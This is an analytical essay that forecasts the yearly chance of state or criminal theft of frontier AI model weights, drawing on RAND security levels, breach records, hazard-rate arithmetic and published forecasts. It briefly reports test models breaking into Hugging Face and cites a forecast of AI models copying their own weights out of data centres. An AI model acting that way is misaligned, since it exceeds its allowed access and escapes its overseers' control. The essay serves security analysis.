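The Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the security reviews when it placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Georgakopoulos's *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council staffer who has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the rating applies to the companies and not to their models, so a closely held model could be better protected than the rating suggests.

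Faisal reported Anthropic's reply that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems. Assessors without that access could miss both good controls and serious gaps. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account, and neither company immediately answered the agency's questions. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told the Financial Times in November that it treats protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance".

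In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it designed its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The company excluded sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of previously unknown flaws, and said that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against them. This scope has changed little since May 2025, when Anthropic described its measures as protection against non-state attackers.

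The August report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to weights. The public version withholds caveats on six of them and does not identify which. Anthropic expects defending the weights to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security is uneven.

Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen proposes isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. Isolation would lower both f and w, supplier controls would mainly lower f, and narrower access would reduce the risk from insiders. These measures could also slow the development of new models, which helps explain why companies haven't fully adopted them. In October, Anthropic said it had built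 a prototype of its key workflows under "extreme security practices". A prototype does not protect the weights in use today, so it is a weak reason to lower a forecast for 2027.

Less is public about other developers. Most of them might already follow the practices that the lower levels require, according to RAND's 2026 report on research secrets, but those levels do not address attacks by capable states.

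### What each attacker would gain

A thief needs computers to benefit from the weights, but not many. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 45 of them could hold a 3.6-terabyte model, and 12 could hold a copy compressed four-fold. Running the model takes somewhat more memory. At RAND's price of under half a cent per thousand tokens, $1 million would pay for more than 200 billion tokens. Any state or well-funded criminal group could therefore run a few copies. Serving millions of customers, or running huge numbers of copies for research, takes far more chips.

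China has the strongest motive. Its AI companies compete directly with the likely victims, and its government could secretly use a stolen model for research, hacking or military work. China also has more computing power than Russia or North Korea, although US export controls limit its supply of advanced chips. RAND cites a remark by Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, which implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

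Russia has the skill to attempt a theft but less use for the weights. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price, so it could not make money by selling access. Russia could still remove the model's refusals and use the model for surveillance or weapons development.

States can get some of this help without stealing anything. Anthropic's recent misuse cases include activity tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic says in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. Attackers have little reason to steal weights if the weaker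 models meet their needs, but much more if they need the strongest model without its safeguards.

North Korea has used hacking largely to raise money, and weights are hard to sell. It allegedly spends about $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, according to RAND, so an OC5 operation with a $1 billion budget would exceed its entire annual spending. Placing workers inside a developer would be much cheaper. Constantin reported that before its stock market listing, Anthropic said in a filing that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them, though the quoted passage does not name a country.

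A criminal group would steal weights to sell them or extort the developer. Banerjee suggests that a government might pay $100 million or more, but doubts that the weights are worth that much. At $100 million, a $1 million operation would break even with a 1% chance of success, if we ignore the risk of prison and the difficulty of finding a buyer.

Criminals who only want to use a powerful model can steal access instead of weights. In April 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several Claude models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights. This appears to be the supplier incident in the count for AI developers.

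### Substitutes for stolen weights

Chinese companies already get much of what they want from American models through distillation. In a joint advisory in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), US agencies accused six of them (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper. They believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is weaker than claiming that it directed them.

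Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The general finding does not depend on those dates, and Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of copying its models.

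In a forecast, distillation mainly lowers *a*, the number of attempts. A government whose companies can approach the frontier by sending ordinary-looking requests to a model has less reason to mount a major operation to steal its weights. However, distillation only approximates the original model, and it works only while the companies can access that model.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are another substitute. Banerjee argues that frontier weights add little value if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. In one writer's opinion, the freely available GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5 (ai.rud.is). A criminal who wants help with hacking may be satisfied with a free model whose safeguards are easy to remove, but a government racing to build better AI may still value a two-month lead.

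### Why unreleased models make theft more attractive

Nobody can distil a model that its developer does not offer to customers. Anthropic's August report described "Model 2", an unreleased model that the company uses heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A thief who wanted that model would have to steal its weights or break into the systems that run it.

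The value of such a theft depends on the thief's purpose. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 led Anthropic's other models by only about a month of progress on a general capability index. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A criminal would gain little from that difference, but a rival developer might gain a lot. Banerjee thinks the case for theft would be strongest for a future internal model that made AI research several times faster, because a country that was behind could use it to catch up.

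Defences against distillation also make theft more attractive, and Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes the other routes. One of its defences paraphrases the text that a model writes between steps of a task, so that a rival learns less from it. ai.rud.is reports that in Anthropic's tests, its defences clearly reduced what a copying model gained in coding and hacking, although the company does not yet consider them highly robust. The US agencies similarly recommended that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

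Substitutes for stolen weights are probably good enough for most criminals. China's incentive to steal could change within a year if developers keep more of their best models to themselves, so the estimate of how many thefts it will attempt should have a wide range.

### The inputs

The estimate covers one leading developer with defences at about SL3. It counts only operations that try to steal the weights, so a campaign to steal customer data does not increase *a*. China represents the state attackers because it has the strongest motive.

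| Attacker | Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criminal group (OC3) | Attempts a year, a | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | Judgement |
| | Chance of a foothold, f | 2% | 5% | 10% | Judgement, with the starting value for state campaigns as the high |
| | Chance of copying the weights from there, w | 3% | 10% | 30% | Middle from the general starting value, high from the large firms' record, low is judgement |
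| China's routine operations (OC4) | a | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | Judgement |
| | f | 5% | 10% | 30% | Campaign record |
| | w | 10% | 20% | 50% | Low and high from the earlier values for general and persistent intruders, middle is judgement |
| A top-priority operation by China (OC5) | a | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Judgement |
| | f | 40% | 65% | 95% | Judgement, guided by repeated campaigns and SolarWinds |
| | w | 30% | 50% | 80% | Low from the large firms' record, middle from the value for persistent intruders, high is judgement |

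All three values of a are judgements, but there is some evidence on the scale of state hacking. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to RAND. If China runs 100 OC4 operations a year, in line with RAND's estimate for top cyber powers, the middle value implies that 1% of them target this developer. The middle value for OC5 is one operation every ten years because even the most capable states run very few operations of that size.

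For OC5, the low and middle values of f correspond to five and ten independent campaigns, each with a 10% chance of success. The high value is based on how often the SolarWinds attackers may have succeeded against the organisations they chose to pursue. A top-priority operation can also recruit employees or work through suppliers, so its chance of entry should be far higher than a single routine campaign's.

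### The results

For China's routine operations, the middle inputs give an expected 0.02 thefts in one year (1 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 1). The probability of at least one theft is then:

P = 1 − exp(−0.02) ≈ 2.0%

| Attacker | One year, all inputs low | One year, all middle | One year, all high | Five years, all middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criminal group | 0.003% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| China's routine operations | 0.1% | 2.0% | 53% | 9.5% |
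| A top-priority operation by China | 0.2% | 3.2% | 32% | 15% |

The two state rows have similar middle results because routine operations are ten times as frequent as top-priority ones, but each has only a 2% chance of success, compared with about 33% for a top-priority operation.

If China has already begun a top-priority operation against this developer, the yearly rate no longer applies, and the chance that the operation eventually succeeds is f × w, or about one in three. A forecaster with credible evidence of such an operation should use that figure instead of the unconditional forecast of 3.2% for the year.

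The criminal row covers one group, and ten similar groups acting independently would have a combined chance of about 1% a year. With the middle inputs, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, half of what the group needs to break even on a $100 million sale. A rational group would therefore rarely try unless it expected a higher price or better odds.

RAND also places lone insiders in OC3, but they need a separate estimate. The earlier examples gave insider rates from 0.0001 to 0.05 a year. The threat from an insider could therefore be anywhere from a tenth to fifty times the threat from one criminal group.

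For Russia or North Korea, a forecaster could keep the success rates for routine operations but assume fewer attempts. One attempt every five years gives a 0.4% chance of theft each year.

#### From three cases to one probability

Setting all three inputs low or all three high exaggerates the uncertainty, as in the ransomware scenario. A better range comes from treating each input's low and high values as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the input follows a bell curve. If errors in the three inputs are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up.

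| Attacker | 90% range for one year | Average over the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| One criminal group | 0.01% to 0.7% | 0.2% |
| China's routine operations | 0.4% to 18% | 5% |
| A top-priority operation by China | 0.5% to 16% | 5% |

The averages are higher than the medians because the distributions have long upper tails. A forecaster who has to give one probability should use the average, which for China's routine operations is about 5%, compared with a median of 2%. The method is crude for OC5, where it sometimes gives a chance of success above 100%. The inputs may also be correlated, since a state that wants the weights more would try more often and put more effort into each attempt. This correlation would widen the ranges.

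### Which input matters most

The next table moves one input from its low to its high value and keeps the other two at their middle values.

| Attacker | Changing attempts, a | Changing the chance of a foothold, f | Changing the chance of copying the weights, w |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criminal group | 0.025% to 0.5% | 0.04% to 0.2% | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| China's routine operations | 0.4% to 9.5% | 1.0% to 5.8% | 1.0% to 4.9% |
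| A top-priority operation by China | 0.6% to 15% | 2.0% to 4.6% | 1.9% to 5.1% |

The number of attempts affects the result most for all three attackers, and it also has the least evidence behind it. In a product, the input with the widest ratio between its high and low values has the most influence. Breach records can narrow the range for f and, to a lesser extent, w, but only the attacker, or someone spying on it, knows how often it tries to take the weights.

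Defences still matter a great deal, because better security usually lowers both f and w. A developer that halved each would cut its risk from a given number of attempts to about a quarter of its previous level.

### Checking the estimate against the record

No theft of model weights has been publicly confirmed, and since the inputs do not use that fact, it provides a rough test of them. With the middle inputs, China's routine and top-priority operations together produce 0.0525 thefts per developer-year, or about one theft across all five developers over four years. If each theft had a 30% chance of being disclosed, there would be a 73% chance that the public had heard of none, so the middle inputs fit the record well.

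The same rate implies a 23% chance that China steals weights from at least one of five developers in a year, close to the top of the 8% to 24% range from the corrected breach counts. This estimate may be too high because it assumes that all five developers attract as much attention as the leader. The rate also implies one top-priority operation every two years across the five developers.

The high inputs fit much less well. They imply about 23 thefts in the same 20 developer-years. With a 30% disclosure probability, the chance that none would be public is about 0.1%. With a 10% disclosure probability, that chance rises to 10%, so a forecaster who thinks state thefts almost never become public cannot rule out the high inputs. Attempts may also have been rarer in 2023 than they are now, which would make the lack of public thefts weaker evidence against a high rate in 2027.

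## Where past breaches are a poor guide

Past breaches help a forecaster only to the extent that the next case resembles them. A firm that lost source code in 2014 was guarding something different from a frontier model's weights, against attackers with much weaker tools. The choice of past cases alone can change the forecast by a factor of eight, and breach rates have changed over time.

### The reference class problem

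In the bicycle example, the theft rate was 3% for the whole town and 10% at the station, and a bicycle left at the station belonged to both groups. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such rates the reference class problem.

Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the reference class problem affects every account of probability that is informative enough to guide decisions, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. Hájek's answer is that probabilities are always conditional. The probability of theft depends on how the company is described, and there is no probability independent of any description. Hájek conceded that a forecaster still has to decide which description to act on.

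The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Frontier developers are the narrowest class for weight theft, but they have a short record and no confirmed thefts. Each of the three classes below is a reasonable compromise between narrowness and reliable statistics. The last column assumes that thefts at different developers are independent.

| Reference class | Reason to use it | Yearly rate | One developer, one year | At least one of five, one year |
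|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected assets at the eight large firms | Longest record for closely guarded assets | 1 loss in 136 firm-years | 0.7% | 4% |
| Break-ins by outsiders at frontier developers | These companies hold the weights | 4 in 16 developer-years, times a w of 10% | 2.5% | 12% |
| Protected assets at Microsoft | States have breached it more often than any other firm on the list | 1 loss in 17 firm-years | 5.7% | 25% |

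The rates in the first and last rows both depend on the same event, the theft of Microsoft's signing key. They differ by a factor of eight because the forecaster divides that event by the history of eight firms in one case and of one firm in the other. More careful statistics would not settle which rate to use, because all three 95% ranges include everything from 0.7% to 4.1%. None of the rates allows for undetected thefts, which would raise all three.

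In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended that forecasters start from the results of similar past cases and only then adjust for the case at hand. Kahneman later called this the outside view, and called forecasting from the details of a single case the inside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, describes his best-known example, a team writing a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish within 30 months. One of them then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years, and this team ended up taking eight years.

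Forecasters of weight theft lack the obvious set of comparable cases that the curriculum team had. Someone who picks Microsoft as the reference class has already judged that states will pursue AI weights as hard as they pursued government email. That is an inside-view judgement, even though the result looks like a base rate.

### How AI is changing the attack rate

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that attackers were combining software designed to test an organisation's own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent given only basic instructions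 found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

The increase in breaches may be large. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Reuters surveyed 16 security firms and found rises of 30% to 100%, and that some firms were turning away clients. But these firms see only organisations that ask for help, and few of those resemble a frontier developer.

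Attack rates were already changing before this. The NCSC handled 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. If attacks were independent and came at a constant rate, the difference between the two years would have a standard deviation of about 17, but the actual difference was 115. Chance would be a very poor explanation even if clustering doubled the standard deviation, although the agency may have changed what it counts as significant.

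Expert opinion has also gone out of date quickly. In July 2025, about fifty specialists at a Washington roundtable broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI was incremental, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign in which Claude did most of the hands-on work. On 3 November 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen the exploitation of flaws rise to match the surge in their discovery. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Even a national agency with an unusually wide view of attacks can evidently take weeks to recognise that the rate has changed, and a forecaster who relies on public breach records will take longer.

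#### Which inputs rise

The NCSC's findings have different implications for the three factors in the estimate: attempts (a), the chance of a foothold (f) and the chance of getting from there to the weights (w).

When attacks become easier, organisations in general face more attempts, but the share aimed at model weights rises only if more attackers decide to go after them. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals fundamentally. A state that already wants the weights can make more attempts, while a gang that wants ransom payments will mostly attack more hospitals and manufacturers.

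The effect on f depends on the target. The NCSC saw attackers exploit no new weaknesses, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. A developer at about SL3 has probably fixed most such weaknesses, but may not have found them all. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that a key forgotten for years can now be found in minutes.

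The agency also said these attacks are noisy and easy to detect. For now, that should lower w for an attacker who relies on the same tools. The NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

Well-patched targets may not stay safe from AI-assisted attacks either. On 1 December the NCSC responded to news that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking range built by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. A range is a practice network for simulated attacks, and this one contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). RAND's experts had given amateurs the lowest score for finding and using an unknown flaw, and leading state groups the highest. If models can do this work, lower-tier attackers will gain abilities that RAND attributed to higher tiers. The estimates of f for criminal groups would then need to rise, though this result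 does not show by how much.

### What AI does for defenders

Defenders are using AI to find flaws too. NCSC head Richard Horne said in November that large technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. Each fix removes a possible way in if companies install it before attackers exploit the flaw. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* covered the agency's warning to prepare for a surge of urgent updates.

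Finding flaws is the easier part of defenders' work. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker's agent can fail a hundred times with little consequence, but a defensive agent can itself cause damage by wrongly shutting down a working system. Participants at the Washington roundtable named other obstacles, including the cost of fitting new tools into old systems, compliance rules, and analysts who already receive more alerts than they can examine.

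Some of those participants expected AI to make software flaws rarer and attacks on people, such as convincing impersonation, more common. For a frontier developer, this would shift risk from software to staff. A forecaster who saw fewer exploited flaws and lowered f in proportion would overlook the added risk from attacks on staff.

The balance between attackers and defenders could also change over time. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compared the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but clears the undergrowth that feeds such fires. On that view, the rate of intrusions rises while attackers work through old flaws and later falls. Frontier developers have the money and AI models to fix their own flaws early, so intrusions against them may peak sooner than at most firms, though their suppliers may take longer to fix theirs.

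### What more attempts do to the estimate

The next table starts from the middle inputs for a single leading developer and multiplies only the number of attempts.

| Attacker | One year: unchanged | Doubled | Tenfold | Five years: unchanged | Doubled | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criminal group | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| China's routine operations | 2.0% | 3.9% | 18% | 9.5% | 18% | 63% |
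| A top-priority operation by China | 3.2% | 6.3% | 28% | 15% | 28% | 80% |

Doubling the attempts nearly doubles the smaller probabilities, but a tenfold rise has much less than ten times the effect on the larger ones.

A tenfold increase in attempts is a plausible extreme for routine operations, where AI can do much of the work of the 100-person team RAND describes. It is hard to believe for top-priority operations, because it would mean one against this developer every year, and cheaper software does not bring a tenfold increase in recruiters, planners and political approval. For those operations, AI is more likely to raise the chance of success than the number of attempts.

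The table also assumes that the rate jumps once and then stays put. If the rate keeps changing, the forecaster adds up the hazard over the whole period:

P = 1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ))

Here h₁ is the expected number of thefts in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on. For China's routine operations, h₁ is 0.02. The table compares a constant rate with two growth rates. One of these, 19% a year, is the growth that Wheatley and colleagues found for hacking breaches of more than a million records.

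| Growth in the hazard rate | Chance in year 1 | Chance in year 5, if no theft before | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 19% a year | 2.0% | 3.9% | 14% |
| Doubling every year | 2.0% | 27% | 46% |

All three forecasts are identical for the first year, so a single year without a theft could not distinguish between them. By the fifth year they differ by a factor of almost 14.

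Past averages also understate the risk when the rate of theft is rising. If the rate has doubled every year for four years and doubles again, next year's rate will be more than four times the four-year average. More than half of the thefts expected over those four years would fall in the latest year, for which a lack of reported thefts is the weakest evidence that none occurred.

### Why attackers are unlike accidents

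Past breaches are a weaker guide to the theft of model weights than past fires are to an insurer forecasting new ones, because attackers can choose the most valuable target. Horne drew a similar distinction in a lecture reported by Computer Weekly. He said that hostile states were behind three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical UK infrastructure, and that organisations should treat cyberattacks as an "ongoing contest between capable adversaries" and not simply as a risk to manage.

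A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the weights are worth V to an attacker who can choose how much to spend on stealing them. Spending x gives a chance of success of 1 − exp(−x/c), where c measures how expensive the defences make the attack. The attacker chooses x to maximise the expected profit:

V × (1 − exp(−x/c)) − x

Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(−x/c) = c/V. The chance of theft is therefore 1 − c/V if V is greater than c. If V is less than c, every dollar spent returns less than a dollar, so the attacker doesn't try.

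| Value of the weights, V | c = $50 million | c = $100 million | c = $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | 44% | No attempt | No attempt |
| $200 million | 75% | 50% | No attempt |

If c is $100 million, a developer whose weights are worth $90 million could go decades without an attempt. If the value then rose to $200 million, an attacker would spend $69 million and succeed half the time. Nobody could have predicted this from the decades without an attempt, because the weights had been worth too little to attack. AI that halved the cost of attacking would have a similar effect even if the weights were still worth $90 million.

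Real states don't know V or c as precisely as the model assumes, and they also weigh the diplomatic consequences of getting caught, so the change would be less abrupt. The model still explains why the lack of recorded thefts in 2023, when the weights were less valuable, is weak evidence about 2027. Participants at the Washington roundtable said that developers' security was lagging behind the growing strategic value of their weights, which in the model means that V is rising faster than c.

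In the model, defenders can also benefit greatly from raising c. When V is $200 million, doubling c from $100 million to $200 million cuts the chance of theft from 50% to zero. Doubling the strength of a sea wall would usually have a far smaller effect on floods.

Defenders also respond to earlier attacks. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of its models, so a repeat by the same route is less likely than the record suggests. But attackers can change routes too. Five months after Microsoft shut out the Chinese group that had stolen its signing key, a Russian group got in by guessing the password to an old test account. A company that closes the route behind half its breaches should therefore expect the number of breaches to fall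 by less than half.

### A test on history

A forecaster at the end of 2017 who assumed a constant breach rate would have predicted as many intrusions at the eight large firms from 2018 to 2025 as from 2010 to 2017, because each period contains 64 firm-years. Comparing that prediction with the actual count is one way to find out how far breach rates can mislead.

| Depth reached | 2010–2017, and so the forecast | Actual, 2018–2025 | Chance of at least that many at the forecast rate |
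|---|---|---|---|
| Access or deeper | 5 | 8 | 13% |
| Code or email, or deeper | 2 | 8 | 0.1% |
| Protected asset | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The forecast for all intrusions was reasonable. The forecast for code or email, which matters more for weight theft, was too low by a factor of four. The forecast for protected assets was zero, which wrongly ruled out any such intrusion.

Better statistics would have reduced the surprise. With Jeffreys' prior, the forecast for code or email would have been 2.5 intrusions, with a 3.4% chance of eight or more. For protected assets, the same method would have given a 29% chance of at least one loss. Counting campaigns instead of intrusions would also have helped, because the eight later intrusions came from five campaigns, compared with two in the first period.

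Looking for a trend in the firms' own record would not have helped. Each half of the period from 2010 to 2017 had one intrusion into code or email, and the count of all intrusions fell from four in the first half to one in the second. Wheatley and colleagues' broader data on hacking breaches, which ended in September 2017, gave a better signal. It showed growth of 8% to 19% a year, depending on the size of breach. Applying those rates to the two intrusions into code or email gives a forecast of 3.7 to 8.0 for the second period. The actual count was eight, but nobody in 2017 could have known which growth rate to choose.

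This test is more favorable to the method than a real forecast would have been, because the eight firms were chosen for their size in 2026, and a forecaster in 2017 would have chosen a somewhat different list. The test also counts only public breaches, so some of the fourfold error may reflect more disclosure rather than more intrusions.

The method works better over shorter periods. The rate from 2018 to 2025 predicts one intrusion into code or email at the eight firms in 2026. There were two, a difference that chance could easily explain. A forecaster can therefore reasonably use a recent rate to forecast the next year, but a five-year forecast should allow for a rate several times higher.

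### Base rates or analysis of the target

The best argument for starting from base rates is that forecasters can check them. Testing them against history revealed a fourfold error and suggested ways to reduce it. Nobody can run the same test on an estimate of how often China will try to steal one developer's weights, because the attempts are secret. Forecasters who build estimates from the details of the target are also more easily swayed by a persuasive story. For China's routine operations, the 90% range ran from 0.4% to 18%, a factor of 45, while the three reference classes gave central estimates within a factor of eight of each other.

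Some facts about a target matter more than any average. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that reliably predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given night. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. For weight theft, such facts would include credible intelligence that a top-priority operation is under way, or a developer's decision to move its best weights to a facility with no outside connection. No breach in the record of large firms reflects either situation.

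Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts with simple formulas, and in nearly all of them the formulas did at least as well. People are too quick to find exceptions that seem to justify overriding a formula. Most years contain several events that can look like reasons to abandon the base rate, such as new AI tools, a new security team or a tense month between Washington and Beijing.

A forecaster can combine the two approaches by writing down the base rate and then giving each adjustment a size and a reason. Suppose the base rate is 2.5%, from break-ins at frontier developers. A 50% rise in attempts, towards the lower end of the Reuters survey, would raise it to 3.8%. If the developer has also introduced strict limits on outgoing data, and the forecaster thinks they halve w, the rate falls to 1.9%. Writing the steps down makes it harder to count the same fact twice and lets another forecaster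 reject one adjustment without discarding the rest.

The inside view can also serve as a check on the estimate from past breaches. Its middle inputs for China imply about a 5% yearly chance of theft from one leading developer, close to the 5.7% from Microsoft's record. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecaster chose several of those inputs after studying the same breaches, including the ones at Microsoft.

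## Published forecasts and the yearly rates they imply

Several groups have published forecasts of weight theft, and most of them did not start from breach records. Their numbers therefore offer a partly independent check on the worked estimate. They cover very different periods, from eight months to five years, so a forecaster has to convert them to yearly rates before comparing them. If P is the probability of a yes over t years, the constant hazard rate that would produce it is:

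h = −ln(1 − P) / t

A 50% chance over five years and a 13% chance over one year both imply a rate of 0.14 events a year. The rate covers only events that would resolve the forecast question as yes, which may be a theft, an announcement of a theft, or an accusation against one country.

### The AI 2027 security forecast

Dean's security supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, draws partly on anonymous polls of security professionals. At a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of the 27 participants who responded (78%) agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030. Four were neutral, two disagreed, and another three participants did not respond.

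The 78% is the share of people who agreed, not a probability of theft. If "most likely" means a chance above 50%, each of them implied a rate of at least 0.14 a year across all US companies. Mistaking the 78% for a probability would give 0.29, about twice as high. The answers may be impossible to score, because a theft would count even if it never became public. People who attend a workshop on AI security are also more likely than other security professionals to think the threat is serious.

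In the scenario, China steals the most advanced US model in early 2027. A scenario describes one possible course of events, so this date has no probability attached. If a reader took February 2027 as the median date, the rate from publication onwards would be about 0.4 a year. That rate would not last, because the fictional US developer strengthens its defences after the theft and reaches the highest security level by the end of the year.

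*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, from the same team, estimated that reality was moving about 70% to 90% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. At that pace, counted from the scenario's publication, the theft it places in February 2027 would happen between about May and November 2027. This assumes that attackers' plans slow down along with AI progress, which need not be true.

Dean's prediction that the leading US company would be slightly above the third security level (SL3) in December 2026 can already be tested. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3, so the prediction was a little too optimistic about defences.

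In a smaller poll in January 2025, ten participants gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. Mandiant reports a median dwell time of 122 days for espionage. If the daily chance of detection is constant, victims would notice only about 16% of such intrusions in the first month. The government might detect more than victims do by spying on the thief.

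The same ten participants gave a 41.5% chance that a computing cluster the size of Stargate, OpenAI's giant data-centre project, would meet SL5 before 2028. That estimate now looks high, given where the reviews placed the leading developers. At the earlier workshop, 17 of 27 people agreed that no company would reach SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help.

### How secure a "secure" developer would be

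Dean replaced the "likely" in RAND's security levels with a 95% chance. A developer reaches a given level if it has that chance of stopping an attacker in the matching tier who tries to steal the weights in under two months.

This standard still allows frequent thefts if attackers keep trying. With six independent two-month attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26%

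Over two years, the chance of theft rises to 46%. If all six attempts in a year instead depended on the same weakness, the yearly chance would be close to 5%. A developer could meet the definition and have a yearly risk anywhere from 5% to about 26%, or lower if attackers rarely tried.

A standard for "state-proof" security could cover a longer period, for example by requiring an 80% to 90% chance of withstanding one of China's top-priority efforts for two years. A developer that just met this standard would have a hazard rate of 0.05 to 0.11 a year while facing such an effort. If the effort consisted of independent two-month attempts, the developer would need to stop between 98.2% and 99.1% of them, which is considerably stricter than Dean's requirement. By comparison, the worked estimate gives a developer at about SL3 only a two-in-three chance of withstanding a top-priority operation.

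Dean separately forecast whether AI models could copy their own weights out of the developer's data centres. Dean estimated the chance that the leading US company's best model could do this at below 1% in December 2026, rising to 4% by August 2027 and 30% by December 2027. These figures depend on the scenario's very fast improvement in AI, and they measure the chance of success rather than how often a model would try.

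### Markets on announced thefts

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events. Its market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* covers Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It resolves yes if, before 2027, one of them discloses a cyberattack in which it believes the attackers stole the weights of at least one proprietary model. The attack must have taken place after the market opened.

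On 9 May 2026 the price was 41%, with 36 traders. Less than eight months remained, so the price implies about 0.8 announcements a year across the four companies. The market had opened about two and a half years earlier. If that rate had held from the opening, the chance of seeing no announcements by 5 December 2026 would have been about 8%. Traders could still defend the price by arguing that the rate had risen sharply.

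Small bets can move the market's price. A single bet of 78 mana, Manifold's play currency, moved it from 43.3% to 39.6%, which lowered the implied rate from about 0.87 to 0.78 a year. For scale, the site offered new users 1,000 mana to start trading. Two automated traders bet against a theft announcement, with estimates of 18% and about 25%. The second gave the better argument for a low price, which was that attackers have to succeed and take weights, not just code or data, and the company has to disclose the theft publicly.

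The wording also excludes some events that most people would call weight theft. If the US government accused China of stealing a model and the developer stayed silent, the market would not resolve yes. Theft by an employee might not count either, because it may not be a cyberattack.

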